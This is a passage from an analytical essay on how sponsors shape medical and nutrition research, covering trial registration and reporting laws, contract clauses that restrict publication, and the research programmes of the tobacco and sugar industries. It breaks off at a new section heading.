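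Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) explains that the FDA first sends the sponsor a private warning and waits 30 days, then publishes a notice of noncompliance and waits another 30. It can then fine the sponsor up to $10,000 for all the violations in a case, plus $10,000 for each further day. A sponsor that still had not complied a year later could owe more than $3.6 million.

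In Europe, guidelines already required sponsors to post results within 12 months of a trial's end, but there was no formal way to enforce them. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, a 2018 study, found that half of the trials with results due had not complied. A stricter regulation came into force in 2022, along with a new register called the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). The regulation requires sponsors to supply both a scientific summary of the results and one for lay readers, and national regulators can punish those that don't.

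| Rule | Deadline to register | Deadline for results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors (2005) | Before or at first enrolment | None | Journals refuse the paper |
| US law (2007) | 21 days after first enrolment | 12 months after collection of main data | Fines of up to $10,000 a day |
| EU regulation (2022) | Before the trial, as part of its authorisation | 12 months after the trial ends | Set by each country |

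### Results before and after registration

The most quoted evidence that registration changes results comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had.

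Kaplan and Irvin think researchers in the earlier period could pick their best result and present it as the main one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to present those measures as their main results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Several other explanations for the decline fail. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% and 60%), so tougher comparators are not the reason. Missing trials are unlikely to matter much, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Company involvement doesn't explain the decline either, since 23 of the 25 later trials received some money or free drugs from companies and almost all of them still found no benefit. But the decline could reflect improvements in ordinary heart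 care, which left less for a new treatment to add, or the institute's much greater involvement in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin warn that their study cannot establish that registration caused the change.

Their own list of trials also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the register opened in 2000, two of them as early as 1991. Many of the researchers must therefore have registered when their trials were well under way. Registering late could still have stopped them from changing the main measure after seeing the results, but it is not full preregistration. The fall from 57% to 8% is also too large to attribute to registration alone without better evidence.

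Decker and Ottaviani used a method that depends less on comparing decades. They collected 10,120 p-values from 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. A *p-value* is a probability used to test statistical significance, and a result usually passes if its p-value is below 0.05. They converted each p-value into a z-score, which measures how far a result lies from zero compared with its margin of error. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96.

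If researchers report everything honestly, results just above the significance threshold of 1.96 should be about as common as results just below it, because the threshold is only a statistical convention. Results will jump in frequency above the threshold if researchers adjust their analysis until it passes or leave out results that just fail. In the 1,206 trials registered after they had started, results were 54% more frequent just above the threshold than just below it. There was no significant jump in the 3,604 preregistered trials.

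The difference remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor and controlled for blinding and other good practices. This makes it harder to argue that the difference arises only because careful companies tend to preregister. Neither group showed a jump for secondary measures, which matter less to a drug's approval.

This is better evidence than the heart trials provide, but it comes from an unusual sample. Only 9.5% of the eligible trials had posted an exact p-value for a main measure, and those trials tended to be larger and better designed. The test also misses some kinds of selection. For example, if a sponsor withheld only its clearest failures and published its near misses, there would be no jump at 1.96.

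Other studies disagree about whether registration helps. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect nearly vanished in registered trials, which also suggests a benefit. But Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no evidence that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that registering experiments made no difference on its own, but that experiments with a complete analysis plan showed fewer signs of manipulation. ClinicalTrials.gov does not require a complete plan, and most entries lack one.

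### Outcome switching in registered trials

A register prevents outcome switching only if someone compares the entry with the paper. Between 2015 and 2016, in a project called COMPare, the British doctor Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the papers for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the protocols or register entries from before the trials. They found discrepancies that they thought needed correcting in 58 trials. The papers omitted 354 planned measures and included 357 new ones without identifying them as new. COMPare counted secondary measures as well as main ones, so many of these changes may have been harmless, but readers could not tell which.

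Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The journals had endorsed rules against undeclared changes, and the information needed to enforce those rules was available, but the editors often did not use it.

Sponsors can also change a register entry while a trial is running, often for legitimate reasons. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version, but the main page displays only the latest one. A reviewer who looks only there may see that the registered measure matches the paper and miss that the sponsor changed both.

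### Missing results and unused fines

In the most recent American figures, the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. An independent tracker put the figure at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), an article by a campaign group. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. Even by the lower estimate, about one in five trials with results due had not reported them, nearly two decades after Congress passed the law.

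Companies seem to post trial results more often than other sponsors do. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, looked at trials published in three leading journals between 2015 and 2019. Results were on ClinicalTrials.gov for 78% of the industry-funded trials that they could check and for 41% of the others. Companies have staff to handle reporting rules, and more of their trials may be legally required to post results. University researchers often have little to gain from writing up a failed trial. However, Hughes and colleagues looked only at trials that had already been published in a journal, so their figures don't show which sponsors hide the most bad news.

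The FDA has barely used its power to punish. By July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed only eight public notices, the first from 2021, and no fines. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

One reason is the way Congress wrote the law. According to TranspariMED, FDA staff must search each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it. In March 2026 the agency tried something easier and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. TranspariMED, which had suggested the idea, expects hundreds of results to appear. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had helped petition the FDA to impose fines, worried that the emails might be "more symbolic than substantive".

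The new European system has started badly. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports an audit, led by TranspariMED's founder Till Bruckner, of the first 234 trials whose results were due on CTIS. Sponsors had posted results for 116 on time and 20 late, and nothing substantive for the other 98. The auditors also found 47 supposed results documents that left out data on a main measure, the number of patients, or both. Nobody had checked the files that sponsors uploaded. The register holds more than 8,400 trials, most of them still running or only recently finished, so these early figures may not be typical.

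Health Action International (2026) and other health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency about the problem in June. The agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) promised email reminders, better guidance and a regular public count of trials with results, but did not mention fines. Reminders may still work. Under the older rules, regulators in six European countries began to prompt sponsors individually, and TranspariMED called the effect "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*. Bruckner's team now plans to send each of the 30 national regulators a list of the unreported trials it is responsible for and ask how it will enforce the law.

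## Contracts that let a sponsor block or delay publication

A register can show that a trial has no published results, but a contract clause that gives the sponsor control over publication may stop the researchers from revealing what they found. Two disputes in the 1990s, in San Francisco and Toronto, showed how sponsors could use these clauses. Medical journals and universities then wrote rules to limit such clauses.

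### Betty Dong and the thyroid drugs

People with an underactive thyroid gland usually take levothyroxine, a synthetic version of the hormone they lack. The brand Synthroid dominated the US market, which was worth $600 million a year. Its maker said other versions were not equivalent, and there was little good evidence either way because the FDA had no standard for comparing them.

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, the maker of Synthroid, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare the drug with three competitors. Flint had reason to expect a good result, since Dong had recently published a letter that favoured Synthroid and one other brand. It paid $250,000 for the work, according to *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas* (Sternberg, 1997). Under the contract that Dong signed in 1988, her data were confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without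 written consent" from the company. Drummond Rennie quotes this clause in *Thyroid Storm* (1997). He was a deputy editor of JAMA, the American medical journal that eventually published the study.

Dong's team gave 24 patients all four drugs in random order, each for at least six weeks, without knowing which drug a patient was taking. By the end of 1990 they had found that all four delivered the hormone equally well by the FDA's general criteria. They estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other versions could save $356 million a year.

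Boots Pharmaceuticals had taken over Flint by then, and it spent the next four years attacking the study. It objected to the choice of patients, the laboratory tests, the statistics and unspecified ethical problems. Yet Boots had agreed to the statistical methods in advance, and its representatives had visited about three times a year without raising any serious concerns. UCSF investigated twice, found only minor faults, and told Boots in August 1994 that there was no reason to suppress the paper.

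JAMA accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it less than two weeks before that date. One university lawyer had told her that such clauses had never stopped anyone from publishing, but a new lawyer advised her to withdraw the paper and warned that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. The university feared a large damages claim because Boots's drug business was up for sale and Synthroid was its most important product. The chemical company BASF bought the business in March 1995 for $1.4 billion and made it part of a subsidiary called Knoll.

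Company employees then published Dong's results in a journal where their lead author was an associate editor, without acknowledging the people who had done the study. They adjusted the data for patients' baseline hormone levels, an adjustment Dong's team considered inappropriate, and concluded that the drugs were not therapeutically equivalent after all.

The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996, and the FDA then intervened. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law in promoting Synthroid, and noted that Knoll had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll did not agree to stop blocking the paper until that month. JAMA published it unchanged in April 1997, more than six years after Boots had received the results.

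Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, had told the Wall Street Journal that he stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Rennie acknowledges that one important hormone measure differed between the drugs in individual patients, although the averages were similar, so some doctors might hesitate to switch a patient who was doing well. But this limitation is a reason to publish a criticism alongside the study, as Knoll did in the same issue of JAMA.

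The University of California already prohibited clauses like Dong's. It allowed sponsors 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 more if they wanted to file a patent. But until 1993 it did not generally require a central office to review such contracts, so nobody stopped Dong from signing. Rennie thinks the university could have asked a court whether the clause was reasonable, and doubts the company would have sued if the university had supported its staff. He may be right, but the researchers would have taken a large personal risk by relying on that.

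People outside the university who might have helped Dong also depended on the company. The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, debated whether to ask the company to allow publication and narrowly voted not to. The paper's senior author stayed away, partly because the contract barred him from discussing the study.

### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

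Patients with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions, which cause iron to build up in the heart and liver. The standard treatment, deferoxamine, removes the iron but must be infused under the skin, and many patients find this hard to keep up. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that patients could swallow. Canada's Medical Research Council would not pay for a larger trial alone and suggested she find an industrial partner. Apotex, a Canadian drug company, agreed to join.

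The fullest account of what followed is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with Apotex in 1993 for a trial comparing the two drugs. All information from the trial had to stay secret during the contract and for one year afterwards, except in applications to regulators, and the researchers could publish nothing without Apotex's written approval. The trial's protocol, by contrast, encouraged them to publish and gave Apotex only a right to review their papers. The hospital's ethics board approved the protocol without seeing the contract.

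Olivieri was also following an earlier group of patients in a separate long-term trial. In early 1996 she concluded from this trial that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients, which would leave them exposed to dangerous levels of iron. Apotex disagreed and did not want patients told. The chair of the ethics board told Olivieri to revise the patients' consent forms, and she submitted the new ones on 20 May. Four days later, Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

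Apotex argued that the risk was a matter of scientific disagreement and that it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". CAUT answers that a researcher with reasonable grounds for suspecting a risk must tell the participants, even if others disagree, because otherwise they can't give informed consent to continue. This argument is persuasive whether or not Olivieri was right about the drug, and Apotex could have given patients its own view.

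Apotex's legal position was also weaker than anyone noticed at the time. The long-term trial had a separate contract, signed in October 1995, with no confidentiality clause. The data that worried Olivieri came from that trial, so Apotex had no contractual basis for its threats over them. The threats still led Olivieri to withdraw a conference presentation on legal advice, though she later gave it.

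Olivieri told her patients about the risk. In February 1997 she identified what she believed was a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and she told patients and regulators about it despite further warnings from Apotex. A doctors' mutual defence association paid for her lawyers. The university's dean of medicine asked Apotex to stop its threats and persuaded it to resume supplying the drug to patients who seemed to benefit. But CAUT found that neither the university nor the hospital gave her effective support until early 1999. During this period the university was negotiating a donation from Apotex. In 1998 the university and Apotex agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals, though Apotex later withdrew and gave a smaller sum. CAUT does not show that the donation caused the university's failure to support her effectively,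 but the university clearly had a reason not to offend the company.

The hospital commissioned its own review from Arnold Naimark, a former medical school dean. According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, the review blamed Olivieri for failing to protect her patients adequately and said that her consulting contract with Apotex had conflicted with her duty to report harms to the ethics board. Olivieri had refused to take part in the review. CAUT had intervened in the dispute in 1999, so it was not neutral either, but its inquiry had documents that Naimark lacked. The inquiry found that the trials had already ended when Olivieri identified the liver risk, so she had no duty to report it to the ethics board. The hospital also referred allegations about Olivieri's treatment of patients to Ontario's medical regulator and to the university. Thompson, Baird and Downie's *Supplement to the Report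 of the Committee of Inquiry* (2002) reports that she was exonerated.

Apotex obtained a restricted European licence for deferiprone in 1999. When the inquiry reported two years later, Apotex still hadn't withdrawn its legal warnings, and the company and Olivieri were suing each other.

Checking the 1993 contract would probably not have helped. The University of Toronto's policy, in force since 1975, let sponsors ban publication for 12 months after a project ended if they had commercial rights to protect. The Medical Research Council, which also funded the trial, did not prohibit such clauses either. It paid about $101,000 a year, compared with $128,000 from Apotex for research costs. In March 2001 the university announced that it and its teaching hospitals would no longer accept clauses that could stop researchers from disclosing risks to patients.

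### What each kind of clause can achieve

Some controls on publication serve a reasonable purpose. The table lists the main kinds of control and the number of trials with each. The counts come from *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), which examined the protocols and other documents of 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish ethics committees approved between October 2012 and March 2013. A trial can appear in more than one row.

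| Term | Interest it can legitimately serve | Trials (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only: researchers may reject the sponsor's comments | Accuracy; spotting inventions or trade secrets | 14 |
| Fixed delay: no publication for a set period | Filing a patent; waiting for a trial's main results | 22 |
| Mandatory changes: researchers must comply with comments | Removing trade secrets | 13 |
| Veto: no publication without consent | None that a delay or a limited redaction would not serve | Not counted separately |
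| Data ownership | Applying to regulators; further research | 20 |
| Right to stop the study for any reason | Protecting patients; ending work that is going badly | 23 |

A right to comment is the mildest of these terms, but it needs a deadline. Dong sent Boots her drafts for comment, and answering the company's objections took years.

Patents are the best argument for a delay. An invention generally has to be new when a company applies for a patent, so publishing it first can destroy the company's rights. An application takes weeks or months to prepare, so the University of California allowed 90 days in total. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) argue in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* that a patent cannot justify withholding results completely. They do accept that researchers at one hospital in a larger trial may have to wait for its main results before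 publishing, because separate reports on parts of the data could confuse readers.

A sponsor's right to require changes is reasonable if it covers only defined confidential information. Some AI companies keep a similar right to redact outside evaluators' reports. But if researchers must accept every comment, the sponsor can rewrite their conclusions.

Companies often say, correctly, that they need trial data for regulators, but they don't need to own the data to use them. Apotex's 1995 contract with Olivieri gave the company the data for regulatory purposes, but not ownership or a veto over publication.

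The right to stop a study is harder to limit. A sponsor must be able to end a trial that is hurting people or that the researchers are running badly. But if it can also see the results as they come in, it can end the trial when they look good. Results fluctuate as patients join, so a trial that stops when its results look impressive will often have stopped when chance was inflating the effect. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which trials stopped early for benefit exaggerated the effect by 29% compared with trials of the same treatment that ran to the end. They also give the example of drotrecogin alfa, which Eli Lilly got approved based on a trial that had stopped early because the drug seemed to work. A later trial found no significant benefit, and the company withdrew the drug in 2011.

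In eight of the 42 Danish trials, the sponsor could see data while the trial was running. In another 20, the documents were unclear about whether it could.

### How common the clauses are

Much of the evidence comes from Denmark, partly because the researchers who began this work could not get British trial protocols, according to The BMJ. In 2006 Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues reported on 44 industry-initiated trials approved in 1994 and 1995 and another 44 approved in 2004. The protocols restricted publication in 40 of the earlier trials and 41 of the later ones. In half of the earlier trials, the sponsor owned the data or the manuscript needed its approval. None of the papers published from the earlier trials mentioned the restrictions.

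In a larger study, Kasenda and colleagues obtained 647 protocols with industry involvement, approved between 2000 and 2003, through six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to disapprove a publication or at least review it. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two rights separately, but the wording in many protocols was too ambiguous, so the 86% can't be taken as the share of trials with a veto.

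They also compared the protocols with the published papers. For 197 (74%) of the 268 published trials whose agreements they could read, the paper did not mention the agreement. Another 25 papers implied that the authors had been free to publish, but 18 of those trials had protocols that gave the company a right to review or disapprove. Readers therefore can't rely on a paper to learn what its authors had agreed to.

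In the newer Danish sample, Paludan-Müller and colleagues found explicit restrictions in 29 of the 32 trials that were fully sponsored by a company. The other three were unclear. Only one of the ten partly sponsored trials had such restrictions, which suggests that researchers keep much more freedom when a university or hospital is in charge and the company only contributes money, staff or supplies. Patients heard nothing about any of this. None of the consent forms for the 30 restricted trials mentioned the restrictions, although many people join trials in order to help future patients and might care whether anyone will see the results. (Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.)

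The true numbers may be higher, because these surveys mostly rely on protocols, and Olivieri's case shows that a contract can be much stricter than the protocol for the same trial. The practice also extends beyond drug trials. Rennie cites a 1994 survey of American research centres run jointly by universities and industry, in which 35% of the agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications and 53% let it delay them.

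How often sponsors use these powers is much less clear. The best figure in these sources comes from a survey of about 2,100 life scientists at American universities, which JAMA published alongside Dong's paper. Of the 410 who had delayed publishing results by more than six months, 28% had done so at least partly to slow the spread of unwanted results, or about 5% of everyone who answered. The survey doesn't show whether the sponsors or the scientists wanted the delay. Sponsors may also rarely need to enforce a clause, because researchers who know about it may avoid a dispute.

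### Coca-Cola's agreements with universities

Coca-Cola says it has no right to prevent publication of the research it funds. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) checked this claim against the company's contracts. US Right to Know, a campaign group that Ruskin co-directs, had sent 129 freedom-of-information requests to public bodies in five countries. The replies ran to 87,013 pages but included only five research agreements, with four universities in the United States and Canada.

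Most of the written terms were ordinary. Coca-Cola could comment on drafts, but researchers could reject any comment that didn't concern confidential information. One agreement with the University of South Carolina's research foundation allowed publication delays of up to 120 days to protect patents and other proprietary interests.

The clauses on ending a study gave Coca-Cola more power. Under the South Carolina agreement, the company could end the project on 15 days' notice without giving a reason, and require the foundation to return or destroy its confidential information. A stricter agreement with Louisiana State University, for a study of sports drinks in hot weather, required the researchers to stop work, return the company's data and hand over everything in progress if Coca-Cola ended the study early. They also needed written approval to publish anything before they delivered their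 final report.

Each of these terms has an innocent explanation, but together they could work like a veto on publication. If early results looked bad, Coca-Cola could end the study before the final report, leaving the researchers without their materials or permission to publish. Steele and colleagues found no evidence that the company had ever done this. Coca-Cola had apparently dropped a health programme at South Carolina after months of silence, but they found nothing to suggest that unwelcome findings were the reason. A company spokeswoman stressed the lack of evidence when Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘should upload research contracts alongside papers’* covered their study.

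Five contracts are not enough to conclude that Coca-Cola suppresses research. All five also predate the research principles it formally adopted in 2016, although the company says the research it has funded since 2010 met the same standards. But its promise not to prevent publication is weaker if it can end a study before there is anything to publish.

The emails also show that researchers can negotiate. A draft agreement with the University of Toronto gave Coca-Cola the right to approve or reject any communication about the grant or the related work. John Sievenpiper, the professor involved, objected that this was "very restrictive" for a supposedly unrestricted grant. The company agreed to replace it with a requirement that both sides consult each other in good faith. Sievenpiper already had a relationship with the company, so a less established researcher might not have succeeded.

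### The journal editors' rule and its results

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors said they would not review or publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They accepted that a sponsor might review a manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to protect patents. They said contracts should give researchers a substantial say in the design of the trial, access to the raw data, responsibility for the analysis and the right to publish.

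The editors knew that researchers signed bad contracts because they expected the sponsor to find someone else if they refused. Commercial research firms could run trials more cheaply and with less trouble than universities, and in 2000 they received 60% of the drug industry's research grants in the United States. A rule shared by the leading journals helps because a company that wants a prestigious publication can't avoid the rule by changing researchers.

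A survey of 108 American medical schools, published in 2002, found that they routinely took on industry research that did not meet the editors' standards. In a 2004 survey of 107 such schools, about 85% said they would not approve a contract that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. Kasenda and colleagues, who report both surveys, point out that the remaining 15% would. The CAUT inquiry had seen recent contracts from major drug companies that were stricter than Olivieri's, and research administrators in Canada and the United States had approved them.

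In the Danish figures, publication restrictions appeared in 91% of industry-run trials in the mid-1990s, 93% in 2004, and 91% in 2012 and 2013. These totals don't show whether vetoes became rarer under the editors' rule, because they also include rights to comment and short delays, which the editors allow. The 13 trials in which researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments are better evidence that the rule failed. They made up almost a third of the Danish sample more than a decade after the editorial, and such a term is hard to reconcile with it.

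Enforcement is part of the problem. The editors said that journals should be encouraged to look at protocols and contracts, but did not require it. The 18 misleading papers that Kasenda and colleagues found show that journals cannot always rely on authors' statements. Steele and colleagues propose that journals require authors to publish the sponsor's contract with the paper. They also want companies to list the studies they have terminated, because a study that ends early may never produce a paper to attach a contract to.

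## Tobacco and sugar companies' research programmes

A publication clause gives a sponsor power over a study that researchers have already agreed to do. The American tobacco and sugar industries also influenced research at an earlier stage, by choosing which questions to fund. We know how they did this because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents in the 1990s, and researchers later found sugar industry papers in archives.

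### How the Council for Tobacco Research chose projects

In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies set up a body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. They said it would pay for independent research into whether the link was real. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, the head of a public relations company, had convinced them to support science rather than shun it, because research could also create doubt. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that internal documents from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, confirm that the Council began as a public relations effort.

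The Council's Scientific Advisory Board of respected researchers reviewed proposals much as a government funder's reviewers would. But the Council also paid for "special projects", which did not need the board's approval. From 1966, tobacco industry lawyers made many of the Council's funding decisions. They chose special projects, helped to design them and arranged for the results to reach the intended audience. Between 1972 and 1991 the Council spent at least $14.6 million on such projects.

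Lawyers pick studies for different reasons than scientists do. In a 1978 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, wrote that the special projects were designed to "find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses" in court or before legislators. Lawyers could also help keep results secret, because courts often let a company withhold communications with its lawyers from the people suing it. Brown & Williamson's lawyers screened scientific reports from affiliated companies for this purpose.

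Law firms that represented tobacco companies also paid for research directly. Some projects reviewed the literature on subjects such as addiction, and others examined whether genes, stress or a low-protein diet might contribute to disease.

### Sound research on other causes of disease

Research on genes or stress was useful to cigarette companies because smokers differ from non-smokers in many ways. If smokers are also under more stress, and stress makes people ill, then stress may cause some of the extra illness among smokers. Epidemiologists call this *confounding* and are right to look for it, but a company's lawyer can also use it to suggest that something other than cigarettes caused a particular person's illness.

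The companies used the same approach when evidence grew that second-hand smoke harms non-smokers. In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded two kinds of project. Bero's figures cover 1989 to 1993.

| | Peer-reviewed projects | Special-reviewed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed them | A board of scientific advisers | Tobacco company executives |
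| Money awarded | $11.2 million | $4.0 million |
| Main subject | Other indoor pollutants (70% of projects) | Second-hand smoke (almost two-thirds of projects) |

The executives kept control of the research that mattered most to the companies. The scientific advisers controlled most of the money, but most of their projects were on other subjects. Most of the executives' projects measured people's exposure to smoke but not its effects on their health, which may have helped the industry argue that exposures were too low to be dangerous. Six researchers funded by the Center testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry's position.

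Some of this work was bad. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one study that had concluded good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. But research on other pollutants could help the industry even when it was correct. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how Philip Morris used scientific studies in the 1990s to argue that damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking could explain children's breathing problems. Damp and infections do make children cough, so a careful study of either could also benefit patients.

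Suppose independent funders pay for 20 studies of childhood asthma, ten of them about tobacco smoke. The tobacco industry then funds 30 sound studies of damp, infections and gas cookers. The share of studies about smoke falls from half to a fifth, although nobody has published anything false. A journalist or legislator who surveys the literature may conclude that smoke is a minor cause.

This strategy works even better if a company also hides its own evidence about its product. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany, and its executives in the United States decided which results to release. They did not publish studies suggesting that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but the laboratory did publish a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

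### Reviews of second-hand smoke

The archives show what the companies intended, but not how much their money changed what readers saw. *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 articles from 1980 to 1995 that reviewed other people's studies. It tested whether the reviews' conclusions were related to their authors' links to the tobacco industry, their quality, whether they were peer reviewed, the diseases they covered or the year they appeared.

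Only links to the industry made a clear difference. After Barnes and Bero controlled for the other factors, the odds ratio for concluding that second-hand smoke is harmless was 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5. The British Medical Journal news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* described reviews by industry-affiliated authors as "88 times more likely" to reach that conclusion, which makes the common mistake of treating an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they grow very quickly as the probability gets close to 100%. If 15 of every 100 reviews by unaffiliated authors had found no harm, an odds ratio of 88.4 would mean that about 94 of every 100 reviews by affiliated authors did, which is about six times as many. Even the bottom of the confidence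 interval would give about 74 of every 100.

This association is still much stronger than those in drug trials. One likely reason is that the author of a review has more freedom than someone who runs a trial. Few of these reviews were systematic, so their authors could choose which studies to discuss and how much to trust each one. Three-quarters of the reviews also did not disclose who paid for them, so readers could not allow for the authors' interests.

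Barnes and Bero could not reliably tell whether better reviews reached different conclusions, because the odds ratio for quality was 1.5 with a confidence interval from below 0.1 to 67.5. Their study also does not show that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence.

### Refusing tobacco money

In 1998 the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. It closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and made millions more documents public. But in 2000 Philip Morris started an External Research Program with a structure similar to the Center's. According to Bero, three of the programme's six scientific advisers had earlier ties to the Center, and an anonymous committee inside the company helped approve grants.

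Some scientists then refused the money altogether. In 2004 two posters at a meeting of the International Society for the Prevention of Tobacco Induced Diseases acknowledged funding from the new programme. The society's executive committee expressed its regret and endorsed a position statement, published in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004). The journal PLoS Medicine stopped considering tobacco-funded papers in 2010, and The BMJ did the same in 2013. Some universities and schools of public health also refuse tobacco money.

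Requiring disclosure would be a milder rule, but one of Bero's cases shows that a paper can disclose its funding without disclosing who ran the study. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study that linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Tobacco companies wanted evidence that some people counted as non-smokers in such studies secretly smoked, which could make second-hand smoke look more dangerous than it was. They paid for a new study in Japan, which a law firm managed and an industry scientist supervised. The resulting paper, published in 1995, named an industry consultant as its only author and acknowledged money from tobacco companies, but did not mention the lawyers or the scientist. Eiji Yano, one of the new study's original Japanese investigators, did not know that it had been published. Yano still had the data, and later reported that the paper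 had left out results that did not support the industry's argument, and that including them changed its conclusion.

Opponents of bans argue that readers should judge research by its quality, not by who paid for it. The epidemiologist James Enstrom, whose research on second-hand smoke drew heavy criticism, makes a related complaint in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*. He points out that a leading critic had testified against tobacco companies without disclosing this as a competing interest, and concludes that the attacks were "purely a matter of not liking the results". It is fair to ask both sides for the same disclosures. But judging papers one at a time would not have exposed the Center's strategy, since many of its studies of other pollutants may have been good.

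A better objection is that a ban excludes those good studies too. It also relies on authors to disclose their funding, so the least honest may evade it. A ban does fairly little harm to research on smoking, because governments and charities also fund that research and anyone can buy cigarettes to study. It would do much more harm to research on an unreleased AI model, which outsiders cannot buy.

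### The Sugar Research Foundation

The sugar industry began funding research before the tobacco companies did. It set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco companies' new research committee in 1954.

In 1965, the Sugar Research Foundation commissioned its first project on heart disease, a literature review by nutrition scientists at Harvard. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016), in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, used internal documents to show that the foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and received drafts. The review, which the New England Journal of Medicine published in 1967, blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease, played down the evidence against sugar and did not disclose the foundation's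 role.

Newspapers reported this as proof that the sugar industry had shifted the blame to fat. The historians Johns and Oppenheimer disagreed in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018). They pointed out that the Harvard group, led by Mark Hegsted, had just finished a study funded by the dairy industry. It found, to that industry's dismay, that saturated fat raised cholesterol and that sugar had little effect. The sugar industry offered the scientists money for a review only after hearing about these findings. Johns and Oppenheimer add that most experts already blamed fat, that food companies funded scientists on both sides, and that journals did not yet require authors to disclose such funding. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) quotes their warning against demonising privately funded scientists "almost as a reflex".

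Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied in a letter, *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, that the review had used a double standard when it assessed the evidence against sugar, and that Hegsted's earlier clashes with the dairy industry had no bearing on this. They also denied having concluded that the review shaped policy. In a response published alongside the letter, Johns and Oppenheimer said that members of Kearns's group had told journalists the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They saw no evidence that the scientists would have written anything different without the sugar money.

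Johns and Oppenheimer are probably right about the scientists, who had just found that sugar had little effect on cholesterol and would naturally say so in a review. Their earlier work had also displeased a sponsor. But the foundation's role could still be harmful. It found respected scientists whose results already suited it and paid them to present their opinion in a leading journal, which is what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". Readers could not know that a sugar trade body had chosen the subject and seen the drafts.

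### The unfinished rat study

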